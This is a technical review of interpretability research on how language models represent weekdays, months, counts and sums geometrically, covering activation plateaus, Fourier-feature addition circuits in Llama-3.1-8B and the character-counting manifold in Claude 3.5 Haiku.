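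At the input, the days are certainly separate, and no token lies halfway between "Monday" and "Tuesday". *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that a model's token vectors form a finite, separated set, so there is no natural way to move smoothly from one to another, as there is between two images. Activations in later layers can vary more because attention adds information from earlier words. The activation at "Monday" could therefore move when the words before it are "very late on".

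Sensible output from points on the curve doesn't prove that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, samples points along a fitted spline and steers a model with them. The points should produce only valid values of the concept and should together cover all of them. A ring would pass this test if every point between Monday and Tuesday produced one of those two days, even if no point meant Monday evening.

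### Early and late in the day

The circles that Engels and colleagues first found had the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the activations from layer 30 of 32 in the main plane of the activations for plain weekdays. The "very early" points lay towards the previous day and the "very late" points towards the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. This plot was the first evidence that the ring might represent time continuously, but they reported no intervention and no comparison with phrases unrelated to time.

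Gupta and colleagues gave language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, sentences that named a clock time and then a day, and recorded the activation at the day's name. If the ring were a continuous clock with each day's centroid at noon, each day would span about 51 degrees, and a time just before midnight would lie about 26 degrees from the centroid. Early and late times shifted the activations in the directions that Engels and colleagues had reported, but by 6.3 degrees at most. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size, so the shifts from clock times may have little to do with time.

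The model did represent the time of day, but mostly outside the plane of the weekday ring. The ring lay in the plane of the second and third principal components, and 99.8% of the variation among the average activations for different hours was outside that plane. The first principal component accounted for 19.5% of the variance, and nearly all of the variation along it was between hours.

For the intervention, they used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day and calculated the average hour the model predicted across 625 ways of writing a time. If the ring worked as a continuous clock, halfway to Thursday would be twelve hours later. The average prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

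They then took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that pointed along the ring, and steered by the same distance in the remaining direction. Steering towards "early" changed the predicted hour by −1.8 hours, and steering towards "late" changed it by +1.1 hours. A random direction of the same length changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The comparison is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the ring to track the time of day, at least when it predicts an hour.

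### Between two possible days

Points between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is right. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to "sometimes" on each. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop of each sentence.

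For sentences that named two possible days, the activations gathered near the directions of those two days. If the model had averaged the two days' points on the circle, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would have produced a point inside the circle, in Tuesday's direction. As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved inwards. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence clearly indicated one day. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The activations' angle to the nearest day's direction stayed at about a fifth of the angle between neighbouring days.

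When a sentence favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations were near that day's direction. The model seems to represent one day, and to do so more weakly when the sentence makes the day less certain, which fits Olah's rule that scaling a feature changes its intensity. The distance from the centre of the plane is therefore the coordinate that varies meaningfully, not the angle between the days.

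A researcher who averaged these activations before plotting them could easily have missed this, because the average of two separate groups lies between them even if hardly any single activation does.

Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for days that were two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly. The evidence is therefore weakest for pairs like Monday and Tuesday, where a continuous ring would be most plausible.

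### Weekdays in ordinary text

Both tests require researchers to guess what the gaps might represent. A broader approach is to see where the model represents the days when it reads ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane in layer 28 and studied the other 32,799.

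Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the gaps between days initially seemed to contain many activations. But the earlier text in each excerpt might have moved all seven days in the same direction without turning any of them towards the next. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the final word of each excerpt with every day in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any movement that all the days share but would leave a rotation visible.

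The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven separate groups. The shared movement had accounted for about 87% of the scatter, measured by squared distance. Context therefore mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it, much as we would expect if the model added a context vector to a day vector. This also makes an activation's raw position in the plane hard to interpret. A Monday in one text can land where a Tuesday would be in another, although neither represents a time between them.

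### Activation plateaus

Another kind of test measures how strongly the rest of the model responds to each part of the ring. It relies on the finding that small changes to a language model's activations often have little effect on its output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated early activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. When the activation came from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The researchers called this flat region an activation plateau, and they found none around activations drawn at random.

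Moving gradually from one text's activation to another's often barely changes the model's output near either end, but changes it sharply at a boundary in between. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that untrained models lack these stable regions and that the boundaries sharpen with training and model size. The regions seemed to match differences in meaning.

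Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, studied how they form in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved an early activation gradually from one text's value to the other's. If *A* and *B* are the model's outputs for the two texts and *x* is its output along the way, they measured

*d* = ‖*x* − *A*‖/(‖*x* − *A*‖ + ‖*x* − *B*‖)

Without plateaus, *d* rises steadily from 0 to 1, whereas with them it stays near 0, jumps, and then stays near 1. The plateaus were flatter and the jump was sharper when there were more layers between the change and the measurement. Holding the output of the attention heads constant made little difference, but holding the output of the blocks of neurons constant removed the plateaus.

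If real activations tend to sit on plateaus, a map of sensitivity around the weekday ring could show which parts of it the model treats as familiar. Gupta and colleagues fitted a ring at layer 2, using the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues. They took 140 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and replaced the activation *a* at the day's name with

*a* + *σ*(*u*) − *c*

where *c* is the centroid for the original day and *σ*(*u*) is the chosen point on the spline. This keeps the rest of the information in the activation. They avoided questions that require a weekday as the answer, because those might force the model into one of seven choices. The seven days had 74% of the probability at the answer to a calendar question, but only 2% at the end of these sentences.

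They then calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much a tiny change in each number of the layer 2 activation affects each number of the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity to changes in every direction. In Llama, the size had seven minima, one at each day. The minima continued outwards beyond the ring like spokes, which agrees with Engels and colleagues' finding that moving away from the centre generally leaves the day unchanged.

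The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at them.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Steering around Llama's ring in equal steps gave a matching result. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, so the model responded almost as if only seven states were available. The contrast became stronger at later layers. Steering at layer 28 instead produced smoother changes. The same difference appeared on Wurgaft and colleagues' own calendar questions, which suggests that steering was smooth in that study because it was done so close to the output.

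### What the seven minima show

The model's seven weekday tokens account for part of the ring's seven-step pattern, but not all of it. Gupta and colleagues removed the scores for all the weekday tokens before calculating the output probabilities. The changes in the output became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The tokens with the most regular sevenfold pattern were not names of days, and their output vectors were no closer to those of the weekdays than random tokens' vectors were.

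The large values in the table are for movement along the ring, and they show that Llama and Mistral read the angle in steps. The table is weaker evidence about which activations are familiar. If low sensitivity is a sign of familiarity, the relevant row is the last one, where the difference is 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL. Sensitivity along the ring can't be used as a sign of familiarity, because a model that read a quantity continuously should be sensitive all along its curve, where any movement would change the value.

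Some evidence supports treating plateaus as a sign of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features. When these features matched those of real activations in sparsity and in the angles between them, the artificial activations resembled real ones in a test of sensitivity to different directions, but they still lacked the plateaus that real ones have.

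The link isn't reliable enough to work as a test on its own, though. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found pairs of real texts for which the output changed almost steadily, with no clear plateau at either end. In a related result, Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards other real activations than to random changes. But after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, Heimersheim warned that the difference might be largely due to the original baseline.

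It is also unclear why plateaus exist. One theory is that a network in superposition, which computes with many overlapping features, has to suppress small amounts of interference while letting real features through. This theory predicts that a change in the direction of a single feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large change split between two features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

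They estimated feature directions from pairs of sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and fitted the size of the response to

*w₁*|*v₁*|*ᵖ* + *w₂*|*v₂*|*ᵖ*

where *v₁* and *v₂* are the amounts of change along two directions and *w₁* and *w₂* are the model's sensitivities to them. If *p* is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the total size of the change matters. They found a *p* of about 2.3 for these directions and about 2 for random ones. With equal sensitivities, a *p* of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times as far to leave the plateau. This fits the theory, but the effect is small. Heimersheim also took part in most of this research, including the weekday study, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

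Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can conclude less from low sensitivity because the cause of plateaus is uncertain, and that their choice of spline might affect how sensitive the model appears between the days. The spline's path is a guess, and another might pass through more familiar activations. Another gap is that the sensitivity map covers the ring at layer 2, while the tests of doubt and web text were done at layer 28.

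The case for seven states therefore rests on the results taken together. The time-of-day experiment is the most convincing part because it doesn't depend on plateaus. But the days of the week are inherently discrete, so they are a poor guide to how models represent colours, temperatures or quantities.

### A quantity without gaps

The average of a set of numbers can take any value, so the points in between are useful to a model that estimates it. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. They chose this model because it has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number can be compared directly with the curve. They varied the curve's average from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100. In other lists, they kept the average at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200.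 They recorded activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number.

The number tokens are as discrete as the weekday tokens, but the activation at a comma can combine information from hundreds of them. A small change in the average changes this combination only slightly, so discrete inputs can produce a smooth curve.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell the nine averages apart. On held-out activations, its accuracy was 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last (guessing would give 0.11). Nine separate states could produce the same accuracy, so the researchers also examined the probe's nine vectors. These changed gradually with the average, and the vector for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs of averages, but less well on distant ones, which suggests that the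 direction separating neighbouring averages changes along the curve. The weekdays might pass some of these tests too, since neighbouring days have similar vectors. The stronger argument for continuity is that inputs can fall between the nine averages, such as a list with an average of 325.

The curve seems to represent an estimate that gives more weight to recent numbers. Llama's predictions had adjusted within 300 numbers after the average changed from 300 to 700, which happened 1,000 numbers into the list. At that point, an observer who assumed the whole list came from one bell curve would still estimate an average of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. When the list kept switching between the two averages, Llama adapted faster after later switches.

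Interpolation can fail even for a continuous quantity. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for new combinations of average and standard deviation. They started from the point for an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then added the movement along the curve of averages to the movement along the curve of standard deviations. The predicted points missed the real centroids, so the two curves are not enough to reconstruct the surface that contains both quantities. They also steered along a path calculated from the probe's vectors, but this kept the standard deviation steady only for averages between about 300 and 500.

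These experiments don't show whether early layers respond to the average smoothly or in steps. Sarfati and colleagues steered in the last layer, and the weekday ring also looks smooth when researchers steer close to the output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives somewhat better evidence for colours and temperatures, because steering at layer 19 changed the outputs smoothly. But that layer is still much closer to the output than layer 2, where the weekday steps were clearest. Gupta and colleagues leave the same test on colours to future work.

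## How a language model adds days and months

A language model could use a ring of weekdays for arithmetic even if nothing lies between the ring's points, because adding two days only requires moving from one point to another. Rotation is therefore the natural guess for how a model adds days and months, especially since small networks trained on modular addition compute with circles. A model that worked this way would answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating halfway around the circle of months from August.

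*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same addition mechanism for "6+8=", and only the conversion depends on the calendar.

Researchers asked Llama about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, such as "twenty months after October". They also gave it 10,000 ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. Llama's mistakes were the first hint that it doesn't add months by rotation. A rotation should be equally easy wherever it starts, so four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But Llama answered every month question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less,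 and its accuracy fell to 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and to 31% for totals from 25 to 36.

This pattern is only suggestive. In the study by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, answered almost every month question correctly, and more than half of those questions go past December. The difficulty of such questions therefore depends on the model, the wording or the scoring, so the evidence against rotation has to come from interventions.

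### Finding where the inputs combine

At the final token, where the model produces its answer, one activation may contain the starting month, the offset and part of the answer, so replacing the whole activation can change all three at once. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a small part of the activation that holds a single variable. Earlier methods assigned each variable its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS so that a variable could lie along any set of directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

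The researcher begins with a simple hypothesis about the variables and how they determine the answer. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April, and a second prompt asks for six months after October. If some part of the activation holds only the starting month, then copying that part from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. The new activation is

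*h* = *h*₁ + *RRᵀ*(*h*₂ − *h*₁)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations for the two prompts and the columns of *R* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts *R* until such swaps produce the predicted answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that do so on pairs of prompts left out of the fitting.

Feucht and colleagues ran a separate search for each task and variable, with 3,584 pairs for fitting and 512 for testing. They used only prompts that Llama answered correctly. The table gives the results before and after the block of neurons in layer 18.

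| Task | Starting value, before the block | Offset, before the block | Answer, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, so the model seems to combine its two inputs in this block. Swapping whole activations supports this timeline, with the offset reaching the final token around layer 15 and the starting value by layer 18. In ordinary addition, the two numbers are harder to separate before the block, perhaps because the model has already begun to mix them.

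Separate searches on different tasks all found a sharp change at the same place. This is stronger evidence than high accuracy, because *R* has about 33,000 adjustable numbers when *k* is 8 and the test pairs are new combinations of a limited set of prompts. For example, Llama answered only 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly.

If the model rotated a circle of months, a circle should be present where the inputs combine. Feucht and colleagues looked for one with circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues. They found a circle for the starting day or month at that word, in layers throughout the model. But at the final token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the inputs had combined.

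The missing circle at layer 18 is weak evidence by itself, because the probes used only the first five principal components. Engels and colleagues also found no obvious circle of answers in the leading components at layer 25 of Mistral 7B. A clear one appeared only after they used regression to subtract what the starting day and the delay could explain separately. Llama's layer 18 could have a circle hidden in a similar way.

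### Swapping sums with calendar questions

A more direct test compares questions with the same answer but different totals. One month after February and three months after December are both March, but the totals are 3 (2 + 1) and 15 (12 + 3). On a circle of 12 months, 3 and 15 are the same point. If the model adds ordinary numbers first, its representations of the two totals should still differ just after it combines the inputs.

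Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the answer in month questions and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. They did this by joining the subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks. Copying from "six months after August" made the model output 14, whatever sum the prompt contained. The model never output a month, and questions with the same answer month but different totals led to different numbers, which a single point on a month circle can't explain.

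The swap at layer 18 produced the expected total more than 60% of the time, counting outputs exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, as correct. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the totals are always small.

They also applied the swap to month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly. For "twenty months after October", the swap revealed the correct total, 30. The total was correct in 63% of these swaps, which means the model had added correctly but made a mistake when converting the total into a month. The other 37% could include both incorrect totals and failed swaps, so the share of mistakes that arise in the conversion may be higher.

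The swap also works in the other direction. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question makes the model answer February. At layer 18, these swaps gave the expected result at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy on questions with similar totals.

The results for weekdays are less clear because weekdays have no standard numbering. With Monday as 1, the totals revealed by swaps were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5. A later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings agree if the model ignores the tens digit, because counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10. But Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. The evidence for months and hours is therefore stronger.

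### Numbers as angles

The total at layer 18 has its own geometry, made up of Fourier features. A Fourier feature with period *T* represents a number *n* as a point on a circle, at an angle of 360*n*/*T* degrees. Numbers that are *T* apart share the same point, so one circle can't distinguish them, but several circles with different periods can. The table shows the angles for the numbers in the August example, with the month circle for comparison.

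| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Month circle (period 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 180° |
| 8 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 240° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 60° |
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 60° |

In every column, the angles for 6 and 8 add up to the angle for 14, after subtracting any full turns. We can therefore still describe the addition as a rotation, but on circles that suit decimal numbers rather than months. 14 and 2 are the same point on the month circle but different points on the circles with periods 5 and 10, which is why a swap can reveal 14 instead of 2. 14 and 4 share a point on both of those circles, but a circle with period 20 separates them, with 14 at 252 degrees and 4 at 72.

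The period 10 angle already determines the other two, so periods 2 and 5 may seem unnecessary. They help to rule out nearby numbers. Suppose later layers gave each candidate answer *c* the score

Σ cos(2π(*n* − *c*)/*T*), summed over the periods

With period 10 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81, so a little noise could change the result. Adding periods 2 and 5 raises the right answer's score to 3 and lowers its neighbours' scores to 0.12. Period 2 contributes much of the difference because it puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides of its circle.

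Earlier work had found such features in ordinary addition. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that a language model first approximates a sum and then works out its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In that model, the blocks of neurons mainly estimated the size of the sum and the attention layers found the remainders. In Llama, by contrast, a block of neurons computes the remainders, so models that represent numbers in similar ways can still use different components for the same calculation.

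Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line. A point that moves around a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as

*C*[*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the activations and the list includes a cosine and a sine for each period. They tested the fit in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by running it on one sum and then replacing the activation for the first number with the helix's version of another number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the corresponding answer by 7.21. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34, and nine principal components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such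 effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that any set of points would do.

A line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that explained 99.7% of the variance in the first 50 principal components for the numbers 0 to 99. Adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. More than 70% of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave were off by exactly ten. An error of ten leaves the angles for periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged.

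Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that models add with the clock algorithm, which adds angles on a circle. They identified the attention heads and blocks of neurons involved in addition in GPT-J, but could not isolate the calculation that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. Their helix for the sum also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other models.

### Steering the total

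Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the cosine and sine of a sum's angle from Llama's activations on ordinary addition prompts. They tried every period from 1 to 150 and reliably recovered 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Without further training, the same probes revealed circles with these decimal periods in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

To test whether the model uses these circles, they changed the total it had computed. For each period, they moved the activation at layer 18 to the point

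10*r*(cos(2π*n*′/*T*), sin(2π*n*′/*T*))

where *n*′ is the new total and *r* is the activation's original distance from the circle's centre. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, steering shifted probability to the intended answers in all four tasks. Probes trained only on sums of numbers could therefore control answers about the calendar, which is strong evidence that the tasks share a representation.

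The factor of 10 is a serious qualification because it moves the activation ten times as far from the centre as it was originally. Even with this scaling, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues infer that these features alone may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the circles, but it doesn't show that the circles contain everything the model uses to represent the total.

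### Twenty-eight neurons

To find what computes the total, Feucht and colleagues examined the neurons in layer 18. Each neuron in Llama has three vectors. Two of them, *g* and *u*, read from the activation *x*, and the third, *d*, is the direction in which the neuron writes its output:

output = SiLU(*g* · *x*)(*u* · *x*)*d*

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative numbers towards zero. The neuron multiplies the two readings, so it can combine information from both inputs.

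The researchers selected neurons that write mainly into the subspace DAS had found for the answer. They required at least 40% of *d*'s length to lie in that subspace, a threshold they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28. For hours it gave 26, 25 of them among the 28.

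They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero, and in a second test did the same to all the other neurons in the layer. The calendar results in the table are for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged model | 28 neurons removed | Only these 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
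| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The short list therefore accounts for most of what this block of neurons contributes to the tasks. The second test left all the other layers intact, so the list isn't a complete circuit. Without the 28 neurons, the model stayed well above chance and got half of the hour questions right, so other parts of the model can do some of the computation. When only the 28 remained in the block, most of the extra addition errors involved large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

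Removing the neurons also reduced accuracy on all six alternative wordings of the questions, for example from 95% to 50% on one about weekdays. Rewording alone could also reduce accuracy. With every neuron intact, the model was right only 19% of the time when the question was about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth.

### What the neurons compute together

Feucht and colleagues found that each of the 28 neurons responds at regular intervals as the total increases, and that its output lies in the plane of the Fourier feature with the same period. The neurons therefore fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

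By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for the starting hour and the other for the offset when the model adds hours. The rest mix the inputs in both readings. One of the 17 has period 5. Its first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is active when the offset is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven. Their product therefore depends on a particular combination of remainders. The clock algorithm needs this kind of multiplication, but the experiments don't show that the neurons follow its exact trigonometric formula.

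Each neuron writes along one fixed line, and its activity sets the size and sign of its contribution, so a single neuron can't point to all the possible answers. A group covers them all by adding its neurons' contributions. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The six neurons with period 5 together produce an arrow at roughly 144 degrees, the angle for that remainder. The other groups do the same on their own circles.

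The geometry also explains the mistakes a model makes when researchers remove particular neurons. Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2, and removing only these at the final token shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers, which are odd when the right answer is even and vice versa. A list that only marked the two neurons as important would predict lower accuracy, but not this pattern of mistakes. The circles predict it because the period 2 feature separates odd from even numbers more strongly than any other feature.

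But the circles alone wouldn't show which neurons produce them, or that ordinary sums and calendar questions use the same neurons. Feucht and colleagues used the geometry to find those neurons, by looking for ones that wrote to a subspace that swaps had already shown to matter.

### Training a model on the shape alone

If the circles help the model to add, making them more regular might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using Llama-3.1-8B and month questions with totals of up to 96. The original model answered 36.3% of these questions correctly. They trained a small set of added weights to move the activations for starting months and offsets towards ideal positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, without any feedback on whether the model's answers were right. The training questions had totals of 24 or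 less.

Accuracy over the full range rose to 73.3%. Ordinary training on the correct answers to the same questions raised it to 71.9%, and also sharpened the decimal circles but had little effect on other periods. The geometric description supplied a training target that worked about as well as the answers themselves, which is good evidence that it captures something useful.

But the sharper circles don't directly explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the activations' new positions on these circles into the original model, accuracy rose just one point, to 37.3%. Copying a random subspace of the same size had an equally small effect. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must also have changed other parts of the activation. The sharper circles may have helped so little because many of the original mistakes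 arise when the model converts a correct total into a month, and a cleaner representation of the inputs wouldn't fix that step.

### What the calendar circle does

Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the day's or month's name in early layers, while the addition that Feucht and colleagues found happens later, at the final token. This difference may explain why Feucht and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the earlier description of the calendar circles as the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks.

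The earlier experiments therefore show that the circle represents which day or month the question is about, but not whether the model then rotates the circle or looks up a number, such as 8 for August. The experiments with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that it looks up a number. The calendar circle identifies the input, decimal circles represent the sum, and another calendar circle appears once the model has converted the sum into an answer.

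This reconciliation relies on results from similar but not identical models, since Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues don't assume that other models add in the same way. They also studied only questions that add forwards, not ones such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months is it from July to September?"

Even in Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues didn't trace how August's place on the month circle becomes the decimal angles for 8, or how the angles for 14 become February. Explaining the second conversion matters more for predicting the model's behaviour, because the swaps suggest that most of its mistakes on month questions arise there.

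## Sparse features and curves as descriptions of the same mechanism

In the addition study, the researchers started with geometry, locating a subspace and using it to find 28 neurons. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues instead started with sparse features and suspected that the features lay along curves. They ended up with two descriptions of the mechanism that determines where Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, ends a line of text.

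Many documents, such as emails, source code and court rulings, have lines of limited width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens. To predict a line break, it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters on the current line, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

In one test prompt, the width is 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the prompt gives atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", and Haiku puts it on the same line. The researchers also broke varied prose into lines at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it gave newlines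 a high probability in the right places.

### Counting the characters so far

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns features shared between layers. Ten of its ten million features tracked the number of characters since the last newline. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. These ranges get wider as the count rises, and they overlap, so two features are active for most counts. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot and together cover the whole space.

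To study the same information as a shape, they then averaged Haiku's layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three, the averages formed a helix-like curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

A linear probe is a simpler method, but it would have missed the curve. It predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line, because linear probes can also predict a quantity stored along a curve, as they do with the years in word embeddings.

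Two interventions show that the model uses this subspace. Ablating it greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a newline, and had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers also replaced the activation *a* with

*a* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ_c*

where *μ_c* is the average activation for a count of *c*. They did this in three early layers and adjusted the previous token's count to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. This is good evidence that the subspace carries the count, but as with the weekday averages, both descriptions predict the result.

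### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for nearby counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and attribute it to fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

Suppose each value on a circle should resemble only its closest neighbours. This is easy to arrange with as many dimensions as values. With only five dimensions, the closest approximation keeps the constant part and the two slowest waves of the similarity pattern, as in the weekday example in the section on theory. The table compares this approximation, for an extremely narrow pattern, with an ordinary flat circle.

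| Distance around the circle | Similarity on a flat circle | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In five dimensions the similarity falls faster at first, which makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart. With 150 evenly spaced vectors of length 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart on the flat circle and 0.059 apart on the five-dimensional curve. But distant values are no longer directly opposite each other, and some become slightly similar again. The extra waves look like ripples in the circle when seen in three dimensions.

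A straight line would separate the counts badly. If neighbouring counts were a fixed distance apart, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1, but transformers rescale activations before using them, which removes most differences in length. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions instead of six.

Gurnee and colleagues show that the rippled shape is optimal for the simplified problem of approximating a chosen pattern of similarities in a fixed number of dimensions. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. These results make the shape unsurprising, but they don't show that training produced Haiku's curve for the same reason.

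### Several heads build it together

The count starts from the lengths of the tokens, which Haiku's initial token vectors already contain. The average vectors for each length, from 1 to 14 characters, form a rippled loop. Attention heads in the first two layers then combine the lengths into a running count. Their outputs affect the count about four times as much as the outputs of the blocks of neurons do.

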